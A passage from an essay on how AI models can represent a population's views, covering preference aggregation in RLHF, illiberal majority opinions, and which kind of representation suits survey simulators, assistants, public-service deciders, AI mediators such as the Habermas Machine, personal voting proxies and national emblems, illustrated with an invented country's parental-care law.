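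Suppose the replies recommend the same three ways of paying for care that the seven voters ranked: children pay (A), shared cost (B) or taxes pay (C). Of 100 people, 60 rank them A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, the totals are:

| Option | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total | Average share who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
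| A: children pay | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0.6 |
| B: shared cost | 60 | 80 | 140 | 0.7 |
| C: taxes pay | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0.2 |

B, sharing the cost, wins by 140 to 120, so the trained model will recommend it. But 60% of people prefer A to B, and 60% prefer A to C, so A would win a majority vote against either one.

B is a reasonable compromise because it is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 40 people. But no one decided to compromise. If the developers had left C out of the comparisons, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40, even though nobody had changed their mind about A or B. Whoever chose the replies to compare would have determined the result without noticing, and nothing in the finished model would show that people had disagreed.

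The majority could also get its way by lying. If the 60 pretended to rank the options A, C, B, the totals would be 120 for A, 100 for C and 80 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that people who supply feedback can have an incentive to do this. The researchers propose training the reward model to estimate a range of possible scores for each reply, because developers can treat a wide range as a sign that people disagree about the reply.

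Learning each group's preferences separately during training can also help. In a small controlled test in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026), this raised a model's accuracy in meeting people's preferences from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

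### How strongly people feel

Neither a majority vote nor the Borda count records how much people care. Suppose each person rates each option from 0 to 1, and the 40 give B a 1 and A a 0. If the 60 give A a 1 and B a 0.9, B has the higher average, 0.94 to 0.6. If the 60 instead give B a 0.1, A has the higher average, 0.6 to 0.46. Each person ranks the options the same way in both cases.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much satisfaction this missing information can cost. They define the distortion of a training method as the worst case, over all possible populations, of the ratio

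$$\frac{\text{highest average satisfaction any model could achieve}}{\text{average satisfaction with the trained model}}$$

A distortion of 1 would be perfect. The analysis assumes that people choose less consistently between options they like almost equally. A number $\beta$ sets how much less. With $\beta$ at 5, someone who rates one reply 0.1 higher than another picks it 62% of the time, and someone who rates it 0.9 higher picks it 99% of the time. This inconsistency is useful because it reveals something about how strongly people feel. If the 60 rate B at 0.9, B would now win about 62% of its comparisons with A. If they rate B at 0.1, A would win about 60%.

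But Gölz and colleagues prove that this is not always enough. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 when $\beta$ is 5. In the worst case, then, even the best method delivers only about 40% of the satisfaction that was possible. Standard training can do about twice as badly when $\beta$ is large. If the model also has to stay close to its original behaviour, as it usually does in practice, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$ or have no limit at all. They describe the result as a model fitted to a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everyone's pooled choices.

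An alternative called Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat on average when people compare the two. These guarantees are for the worst case, and ordinary populations may do much better. A good average also doesn't protect minorities. If everyone in the care example always picks the option they prefer, Nash learning recommends A every time, even though A is the last choice of 40 people.

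Some disagreements disappear if an AI system can give different people different replies. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, their method's distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This works for coffee because each person can drink a different one, but the country will have only one support law. Somebody also has to write the list of groups, which again involves choosing the population.

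### Proportional alternatives

Some researchers want a group's influence to match its size. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) requires that an option's chance of being chosen should not fall too far below the share of people who rank it first. Comparisons between pairs don't reveal that share directly, but they put an upper limit on it. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 40% prefer B to A, and everyone prefers B to C. Then at most 60% can rank A first, at most 40% can rank B first, and nobody can rank C first. The method sets the chances in proportion to these limits, which gives A 60%, B 40% and C nothing.

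This protects the minority, but Kim and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee such proportionality and also always choose the option that beats every rival in a majority vote. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, their method gave every group at least 49% of its proportional share on average, while standard training gave some groups nothing. But people preferred its choice to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard training. An official who asked only once would also hear only one of the options.

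Another approach is to produce a small set of opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains several reward models so that, for each pair of replies, the share of models that prefer one reply follows the share of people who do. In the care example, three out of five reward models would prefer A to B. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) reduced the free-text opinions of 100 people to five statements. It used a standard from the theory of committee elections, under which, if any 20 people could all agree on one statement, at least one of them must approve of one of the five.

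Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, ask how much of this is mathematically possible when many rankings are reduced to a few. Suppose 100 people's rankings are reduced to five, each standing for 20 people. If 40 people put the same set of options at the top, in any order, then at least two of the five rankings can always do the same. The five can also always place options in high positions about as often as people do. They can't always preserve the split on every pair of options, but they can if the options lie along a line and people like options less the further they are from their favourite. The care options, which run from family to state, fit this pattern, but many political questions don't.

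*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) offers a different kind of guarantee, which concerns sampling rather than proportionality, as the title might suggest. When a population has too many people and issues to ask everyone about everything, a decision has to rest on a sample, each item of which is one person's opinion on one issue. If the sample is large enough, the set of decisions that agrees with the most opinions in it will also be close to the best available for the whole population. The sample must be larger when the possible sets of decisions are more flexible, because a flexible set can fit the accidents of a small sample.

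But "best" here means agreeing with as many opinions as possible. If the same 60% of people are in the majority on ten yes-or-no issues, the best decisions agree with 60% of all opinions, and the other 40% of people lose on all ten. Qiu also proves that when issues have at least three possible outcomes and any combination of rankings is allowed, no method based on samples can meet all three of these conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, it ranks one outcome above another whenever people are not evenly split between them, and its ranking of two outcomes doesn't depend on what people think of a third. The Borda count fails the third condition, as the effect of removing C suggests.

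These guarantees all concern opinions on a list that somebody has already drawn up, and they treat those opinions as equally entitled to count, which not everyone accepts.

### Majorities with illiberal values

Suppose 60% of citizens in the invented country think the law should require daughters, but not sons, to nurse their parents. That includes 85% of men and 35% of women. Does a model have to hold this view to represent the country's values?

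The case for including the opinion starts with accuracy. A model that left it out would misdescribe the country, and an official who relied on the model would underestimate the obstacles daughters face. Removing the opinion also raises a question of authority. If a foreign company removes whatever it considers illiberal, the model presents the company's values as the country's, and nobody in the country authorised the company to decide which of their beliefs to keep. Pitkin's account requires a representative to treat people as capable of judging for themselves, which is hard to reconcile with correcting their views without telling them. Countries also differ most from the companies that build models in their views on gender, religion and family, so a model without those views might match a population only on questions where the population already largely agreed with those companies.

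Those who disagree can point out that women are part of the population too, so a model that argued for the daughters' law in the country's name would be acting for some of its people against others. Madison thought nobody should judge their own case, and here the men would be voting to exempt themselves from the work. Pitkin's standard also requires serving the interest of the represented, and it is doubtful that a law does this when most women oppose it and it gives them all the work.

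One proposed solution is to discount what *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, calls "nosy preferences", meaning preferences about how other people live. A man's wish to nurse his own mother would count, but not his wish for his sister to do it. But this would also rule out the original support law, because the 70% who favour it want to oblige *other* people's children to support their parents. Most legislation rests on preferences of this kind, so discounting them all would leave a model with few political preferences to represent.

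A list of protected rights is more workable, because it can rule out the daughters' law without restricting the rest of the argument about care. The list needs authorisation as much as the model does. If the country's own constitution guarantees equal treatment of men and women, a model that refuses to argue for the daughters' law is following a commitment the country has already made, and the charge of foreign interference is much weaker. If the constitution has no such guarantee, the developer may still have good moral reasons to refuse, but it would be acting on its own values and should say so.

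A model can also refuse to argue for an opinion without hiding it. A lawyer may decline to make an argument her client wants, but she may not tell the court that he never wanted it. Similarly, a model could report that 60% of citizens favour the daughters' law, and that most women oppose it, while declining to draft the law.

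## Which kind of representation suits which use

The kind of representation a model needs depends on what it is used for, such as reporting what citizens think of the daughters' law or drafting that law. The answers to four questions about the use largely determine which kind is needed.

The kind of representation needed depends on whether the model informs people or decides for them. If someone else reads its output and makes the decision, an accurate account of the population may be enough. If the output takes effect by itself, as when a model refuses an allowance or casts a vote, the model needs authorisation, because accuracy doesn't give it the right to bind anyone. Whether a model is deciding depends more on how it is used than on its label, so a model described as advisory is deciding if officials have followed its advice in every case for a year.

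People who read a model's account of themselves can often tell when it is wrong. But if an account of mountain people is written for officials who have never met any, somebody has to check it with the mountain people, because the officials can't tell whether it is wrong.

If the people affected would be unable to object in time, approval has to come beforehand. A ministry can correct a bad draft during a long consultation, but it can't easily undo a vote it has already counted.

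A model meant to show a population's disagreement has to keep the proportions of people who hold each view. If the model is meant to settle the disagreement, somebody needs a rule for reaching a single result, and the losing side needs a reason to accept that rule.

### Simulating a survey

Before paying for a national survey, the ministry might try its questions on simulated citizens. If the simulated citizens understand "support your parents" in different ways, the ministry can reword the question. Descriptive representation is enough for this use because the model informs a few analysts who want to see disagreement, and nobody outside the ministry has anything to object to yet.

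The developer may claim that the model predicts how adults in the country would answer questions of this kind to within, say, four percentage points. To test this, researchers would publish the model's predictions for new questions before surveying people, then compare the predictions with the survey results for small groups and combinations of answers as well as totals. If the results regularly differed from the predictions by more than four points, the claim would be false, even if the model's earlier scores were good.

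Salkin would add that this kind of representation suits this use only while everyone who reads the results knows they are predictions. Analysts who treat the output as the people's own testimony make the model a spokesperson for those people.

### Everyday assistants

About a million people in the invented country use a general-purpose assistant for letters, homework and advice. Companies that build such assistants describe the assistant's role as helping users within limits the company sets.

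OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models have to understand people's intentions and values because their instructions don't cover every situation. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The model should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully live up to the document (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

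A model that looks for the intention behind an instruction could easily become a trustee, but OpenAI tries to prevent this. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants, or what future society should choose". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Such a model resembles a frank delegate, and it may not act on a user's extrapolated volition without asking her.

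OpenAI also limits how much national versions of its products can differ. In its *Model Spec* (2025), the company promised that localising its own consumer products would never override anything above the lowest level of guidance, except to comply with the law. Mowshowitz reports that the principles in this part of the document are unchanged. A government that asked for a ChatGPT with its citizens' values would therefore get different answers only where the lowest-level defaults apply, unless it changed the law.

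Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares the company's model Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. By default, Claude gives balanced perspectives on controversial topics, though a business building on it can switch this off, for example for debate practice. Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views because Claude talks to so many people that small nudges could affect a whole society. Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and look for the best way to answer all of them.

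Those 1,000 people are a kind of population, and a model that weighs their needs against one another is acting as a trustee. But all they have in common is the question they asked. They did not appoint the model to balance their interests, and its answers also affect many people outside the group.

Serving each user well may not serve the population as a whole, even if a population is only its members, because users' interests can conflict. Suppose 3,000 families in the invented country apply for 1,000 nursing-home places, and the assistant helps some of them write better applications. Those families improve their chances at the expense of the rest, and if all 3,000 used the assistant equally well, their chances would be what they were before. A brother and sister might also each ask how to make the other pay for their mother's care, and good advice to both would not settle what is best for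 the family.

An assistant can serve its users without representing the population. But it does represent an individual user when it deals with someone else on her behalf, for instance by writing to a nursing home.

The way people use assistants for politics fits this modest description. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often asked questions that could help them make up their own minds, such as where candidates stood on an issue. The assistant may still influence votes, since how it describes the candidates could matter more than any recommendation.

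A developer may fairly claim that its assistant helps users pursue their own aims and describes public disagreements accurately. Researchers could check whether it serves people from the mountains as well as people from the capital. They could also run a randomised trial to see whether it moves opinions more than accurate information does. A clear gap in service or a drift in users' opinions towards the model's defaults would refute the claim. Disch would probably object to treating the assistant as only a service, because a woman who asks it what people like her think gets a description of her group. The trial is meant to detect the effects of such descriptions.

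### Applying rules to individual cases

Suppose parliament passes the support law with an exemption for low-income families, and the ministry runs an assistant that decides who qualifies. The assistant needs formal standing, which means that it applies rules parliament has passed and a minister answers for how it applies them. It shouldn't resemble the population, because a claimant's right to the exemption doesn't depend on her neighbours' opinions, and a model that reproduced the spread of opinion would give different answers to claimants in identical circumstances. It also shouldn't be the claimant's delegate, because it would then grant every request.

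People need representation earlier, when somebody writes the rules. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States changed its system for allocating donated kidneys. The old system considered patients' time on the waiting list and the years of life they stood to gain. Critics asked whether it discriminated against the elderly and whether it took account of medical urgency. After public consultations that included patients, experts and patients agreed on the algorithm now in use, which weighs ten variables. The process took 20 years, and doctors and patient groups widely praised the new algorithm.

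The ministry may claim that its assistant applies the law correctly and that a named official can overturn its decisions. To test this, evaluators would give the assistant several hundred cases that tribunals have already decided, then change details that shouldn't matter, such as the claimant's language or village. They would also measure how long appeals take. The claim fails if the same facts lead to different results, or if appeals take so long that people have to sell their homes before they win.

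Theorists would disagree about cases that the rules don't cover, such as whether a son who drives his mother to hospital every week "supports" her. Burke would let a wise representative judge, while someone who favours delegates would ask what the voters meant. A model has no mandate to choose between these approaches, so it should pass such cases to an official and leave parliament to clarify the law.

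### Mediators and the Habermas Machine

Reaching agreement on kidney allocation took 20 years, which is a good argument for faster methods. In 2024 Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published a study of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator.

As Tessler and colleagues describe it, members of a small group each write a short opinion, perhaps on the support law. One language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32. Another predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the top drafts. The participants then rank those drafts themselves, criticise the winner and rank a set of revised drafts. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the top revised draft. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

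The count uses the Schulze method, which compares every pair of options and can pick a winner even when majorities contradict one another. Suppose nine citizens rank three drafts:

| Citizens | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Children pay | Shared cost | Taxes pay |
| 3 | Shared cost | Taxes pay | Children pay |
| 2 | Taxes pay | Children pay | Shared cost |

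"Children pay" beats "shared cost" by 6 to 3, "shared cost" beats "taxes pay" by 7 to 2, and "taxes pay" beats "children pay" by 5 to 4. Every draft loses to another one. The method therefore looks at chains of victories and rates each chain by its weakest link:

$$S(X,Y)=\max_{\text{chains from } X \text{ to } Y}\ \min(\text{votes for the winner at each link})$$

$X$ finishes ahead of $Y$ if $S(X,Y)$ is larger than $S(Y,X)$. The chain from "children pay" through "shared cost" to "taxes pay" has a strength of 6, while "taxes pay" beats "children pay" directly with a strength of 5. "Children pay" also finishes ahead of "shared cost", by 6 to 5, so "children pay" wins. Five of the nine citizens would rather have taxes pay, but anyone who lost under this rule could at least check the count.

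Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than human mediators' statements and considered them more impartial. Their groups were also less divided after the process. When the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities more than their proportional share. Jarrett and colleagues suspected the opposite in a similar experiment, where critiques that differed from the rest seemed to have little effect. It is therefore unclear how well such a system protects a lone dissenter.

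A demographically representative sample in the UK gave similar results. But the groups had at most five members, and too few people over 65 contributed training data, which would matter for a law about ageing parents. The designers also chose not to judge whether the opinions were well informed, so a group could endorse a statement based on a mistake about the cost of care.

The machine suits its use because it makes predictions about the same people who read its drafts. If it misjudges how the woman of fifty would rank a draft, she sees the result within minutes and can vote against it. Its developers may claim that these participants preferred this statement to the alternatives they saw. Researchers would test this by checking the participants' own rankings and comparing how accurate the predictions were for different groups. If people who write in a minority language kept finding that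 the drafts misrepresented their views, the claim that the machine mediates fairly would fail.

The developers cannot claim to have found what the country wants, because nobody outside the group took part. Tessler and colleagues suggest including more people by seating a thousand residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement of common ground for each table, then combine the statements in two further stages. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, which is an advantage over asking a model to process 1,000 opinions at once. But if three people at every table opposed the support law and each table's statement left out their objection, the later stages would receive 100 statements in favour and no record of the 300 opponents. The designers would have to check that each stage preserves minority views.

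Revel and Pénigaud would presumably accept even a very large version only as a compass. Farrell and Han would ask what the thousand residents could do if the ministry ignored them.

### Personal proxies and Habermolt

An AI proxy could take part in public decisions for people who don't have 15 minutes for every question. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, sets out the case. Voters tell their representatives very little about what they want. In a referendum they can only vote yes or no, so a popular idea may fail because of its wording, and its supporters may have to wait years for another chance. A proxy that accurately represented its owner's views could answer hundreds of detailed questions and check with her when her view was unclear. It could also help people who rarely vote and those who are always outvoted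 in their district.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* distinguishes personal proxies from an AI politician, a single system that is supposed to take everyone's views into account. One such candidacy, AI Mayor, received only 516 votes in a 2022 election. With proxies, authorisation is straightforward because each person controls her own agent. But each proxy represents one person, not the population, and the collective decision comes from the rule for counting the proxies' votes.

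The excerpt also gives the main objections to proxies. A proxy may guess wrong, favour the views of the company that built it, or be hacked. Its owner may come to believe its version of her opinions. Most seriously, people form their opinions partly by arguing with others, and they could lose the ability to govern themselves if proxies did all the arguing. Lazar and Manuali share the worry about losing contact with opponents. Proxies also threaten the secret ballot, because an employer or a husband could learn from a proxy's memory how someone votes.

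The best Brazilian digital twin got almost one choice in four wrong, but a proxy that interviewed its owner should do better. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied such proxies on a public website they had built.

A Habermolt agent interviews its owner and keeps notes on her views. At intervals she chooses, it joins open discussions for which it has enough notes, writes an opinion on her behalf and ranks the statements agents have proposed. It can also propose its own. The Schulze method then picks the winning statement. The owner can change or withdraw anything her agent has submitted, and each week she gets an email about one recent action, normally the one most likely to misrepresent her. By May 2026, 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations.

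Opinions that agents wrote from their notes tended to sound alike. Their similarity averaged 0.745 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive, and agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions that were just as similar. Low and colleagues think the opinions may reflect the models' own assumptions rather than the agents' information about their owners. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. Varied opinions can also be inaccurate, so opinions written by the owners themselves would be a better standard of comparison.

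Only eight of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Correcting an agent usually changes what it will write in future, but opinions it has already submitted elsewhere stay as they are until the owner finds them. Owners have more to check as their agents do more for them. The site also places each new statement in the middle of earlier agents' rankings until those agents next update them, so a person can have a recorded position on a statement that neither she nor her agent has read.

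Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of writing a group statement and concluded that designers have to trade representativeness against usefulness to policymakers. Both language models used as judges rated a statement written to be specific as far more useful than the one the site's own method chose. Their results differed on how much representativeness was lost. With one judge, the specific statement fitted only 26% of agents better than a simple baseline did, compared with 62% for the site's method. With the other, the figures were 87% and 93%, which suggests the loss is small. These percentages exclude agents for whom a judge's verdict changed when the order of the statements changed. Asking the owners would help to settle which judge was right.

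Such errors are tolerable on a website that nobody has to obey, but not in an election. Low and colleagues warn that proxies could distort decisions while making it look as though many people had taken part. The developer of a voting proxy should claim only that it votes as its owner would and that the owner can stop it before the count. To test this claim, researchers would ask owners to answer a sample of questions before seeing their proxies' choices. They would also tell owners to expect some planted wrong votes, then count how many the owners caught. The claim would fail if owners' answers often differed from their proxies' choices or if owners missed most of the wrong votes.

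Letting AI proxies negotiate for people can be easier to defend than letting them vote, because people can reject an agreement before it binds them. For example, a woman's proxy could work with her brothers' proxies on a schedule for nursing their mother, which the siblings could then read and refuse.

AI Frontiers also suggests proxies for children, animals and future generations. These proxies could only be trustees, since the groups they represented could not instruct them and most could never dismiss them. Anyone who thinks representation requires authorisation would call such a proxy an advocate rather than a representative. Burke would find the idea less strange, because he thought a representative could know people's interests without asking them.

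### National emblems

An emblem's audience is everyone in the country, and often foreigners too. It doesn't need to provide information or settle decisions, and there is no reason for it to favor one side of a disagreement. People can object to it at any time, but objecting helps only if someone is willing to change or withdraw it.

The invented government may claim that its model is a national symbol if most citizens accept it as theirs and still do once they know who built it and how. The poll in which half of the respondents receive a briefing would test this, and the claim would fail if acceptance collapsed among those who read it. If most of the mountain people rejected the model while most other citizens accepted it, the government could not say that the model stood for everyone.

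An AI that serves as an emblem can answer a question about the support law by giving the 40/30/20/10 split and naming the survey. Officials who need help with drafting would need more than that, but they can use a different model. Albania gave a single avatar a national costume, a helpdesk and a cabinet post, so doubts about the post could damage the symbol as well. Young would point out that even a popular emblem doesn't give people a say.

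### Moving a model to another use

Suppose the ministry's survey simulator has stayed within four percentage points of real surveys for two years. Officials now use it to choose the terms of the support law. It predicts that 52% of citizens want children to pay for their parents' nursing homes in cash, so the officials write this into the draft. An error of four points did no harm when the ministry was only testing the wording of questions, but now it could mean that most citizens oppose the rule.

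The simulator may also be badly wrong about the Indigenous nation, which is too small for the error to show in the national total. The ministry would then impose cash payments on people who mostly don't want the law.

In a real consultation, the nation would have learned that a decision was coming, and its leaders could have organised against the rule. Simulating respondents gives no such warning, and as Low and colleagues point out, the people being simulated have no way to see, sanction or correct the simulation. A more accurate simulation might give officials the right percentages, but the nation would still have no chance to object or to propose something the officials hadn't thought of.

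Other transfers fail for similar reasons. In the Habermas Machine, predicted rankings only determine which drafts people see. If an organiser skipped people's votes to save time, the same predictions would decide the outcome, and nobody would catch the mistakes. An everyday assistant with excellent ratings would be a poor choice to represent the country in a consultation, because its users rated the help they received, and only 45% of them support the law, compared with 70% of citizens.

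A developer's claim should therefore name the use as well as the population. In the invented country, the claims would look like this:

| Use | Answers to the four questions | Representation it needs | Claim that may be made | Test | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating a survey | Informs analysts; nothing to object to yet; shows disagreement | Descriptive | "It predicts answers to questions like these within four points" | New questions, then a real survey | Real answers regularly outside that range |
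| Everyday assistant | Informs and helps users; they can object at once, others often can't; shows disagreement | None of the population; substantive for a user when it acts for her | "It helps users with their own aims and describes disagreements accurately" | Quality of help by group; a trial of its effect on opinions | Worse help for some groups, or a drift towards its defaults |
| Public-service assistant | Decides claims; claimants need quick appeals; parliament has settled the disagreement | Formal | "It applies the law, and a named official can overturn it" | Decided cases with irrelevant details changed; speed of appeals | Different results for the same facts, or appeals that come too late |
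| Mediator | Proposes statements to participants, who can object at once; looks for agreement | Substantive, for the participants only | "These participants preferred this statement" | Participants' own rankings; accuracy of predictions by group | Drafts that keep misreading some participants |
| Personal proxy | Decides for its owner; she must be able to object before the count; a voting rule settles disagreement | Substantive, as a delegate, with authorisation from its owner | "It votes as its owner would, and she can stop it" | Owners' own answers; planted errors | Frequent mismatches, or errors that owners miss |
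| National emblem | Does neither; the whole country can object; stays out of disagreements | Symbolic | "Most citizens accept it, knowing who built it and how" | A poll with and without a briefing | Acceptance that collapses after the briefing |
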